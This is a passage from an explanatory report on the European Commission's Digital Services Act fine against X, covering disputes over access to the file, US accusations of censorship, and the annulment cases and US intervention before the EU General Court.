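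X's advisers asked for direct access to many more documents. On 30 August 2024 the Commission released 33 of them, but it later refused almost all the others because the advisers had not shown that X needed them for its defence. The 33 included advertising repository outputs that the preliminary findings had not cited. X's complaint is weaker for the repository tests than for the rest of the file, because its engineers could examine these outputs themselves.

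X also called the file incomplete. The Commission acknowledged adding about 15 documents, mostly draft minutes, while the data room was open, and disclosing one document late because of a clerical error. It said it had not relied on any of the added documents. X objected that the Commission had interviewed outside experts instead of sending them formal requests for information, which carry penalties for misleading answers. The Commission replied that it was free to use either method and that it had relied mainly on its own evidence.

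In late November 2025, X's new lawyers asked for access to the file and for feedback on the company's latest compliance measures. The Commission refused the day before it issued the decision.

### The accusation of censorship

The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026 and presented it as proof of European censorship. The Commission did not publish the text until May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). President Trump had also called the fine censorship, and a few weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, as The Star reports.

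Little in the decision supports this accusation. None of the three breaches concerns which posts X allows, and none of the remedies requires X to remove a post or suspend an account. X can comply by relabelling its badge, repairing its archive and letting researchers see data that is already public.

Of the remedies, the demand that X stop misleadingly amplifying accounts with checkmarks comes closest to regulating speech, since it affects which posts people see. But it applies regardless of the posts' content and targets a paid advantage that users may mistake for a sign of trustworthiness. Critics could also point out that the Commission considered the breaches more serious partly because of X's importance for political debate. The accusation of regulating speech is more relevant to the undecided file, DSA.100100, which concerns how X deals with illegal content.

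### The cases before the General Court

Two actions before the EU's General Court seek to annul the decision. X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings brought case T-114/26 in February 2026, and Musk is the applicant in T-121/26. These actions are the first court challenge to a DSA enforcement decision. The court can annul all or part of the decision, and can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. Because the Commission fined each breach separately, X could win on one breach and still owe the fines for the other two.

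On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to intervene in support of X and Musk. As a state outside the EU, it has to show an interest in the result of the case. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) bases this interest on the protection of American digital companies and on the limits international law places on a regulator's territorial reach. It also objects that the Commission ignored the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders are generally not liable for what their company does.

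Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of pursuing "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This does not fit X Internet Unlimited Company, which is based in Dublin and provides the service to Europeans, so it can apply only to the American parent companies and to Musk. The department also complains that the Commission's approach implicated unrelated companies that Musk owns. The preliminary findings did implicate them, but the Commission did not fine SpaceX, The Boring Company or Neuralink. Those companies could still affect the maximum fine, because the Commission refers to the turnover of everything Musk controls as one economic unit without listing what that unit includes.

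Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that the Commission had "a very solid case" and a lot of evidence, and that an independent court would decide, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

The corporate-veil argument raises a real legal question, because the DSA does not define "provider" and the Commission has extended the term to an individual shareholder. If Musk won on this point, the companies would still owe the full fine, which is below the ceiling even when the ceiling is calculated from X Holdings' turnover alone. But the court might reduce the fine, because the Commission relied partly on the size of Musk's businesses when it decided how large a fine would deter further breaches.

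The US objections concern jurisdiction and liability, not the technical evidence. X challenged that evidence in its 2024 reply to the Commission, but it would find the repository tests harder to dispute in court because its own written answers and its auditors' report had confirmed some of the results.
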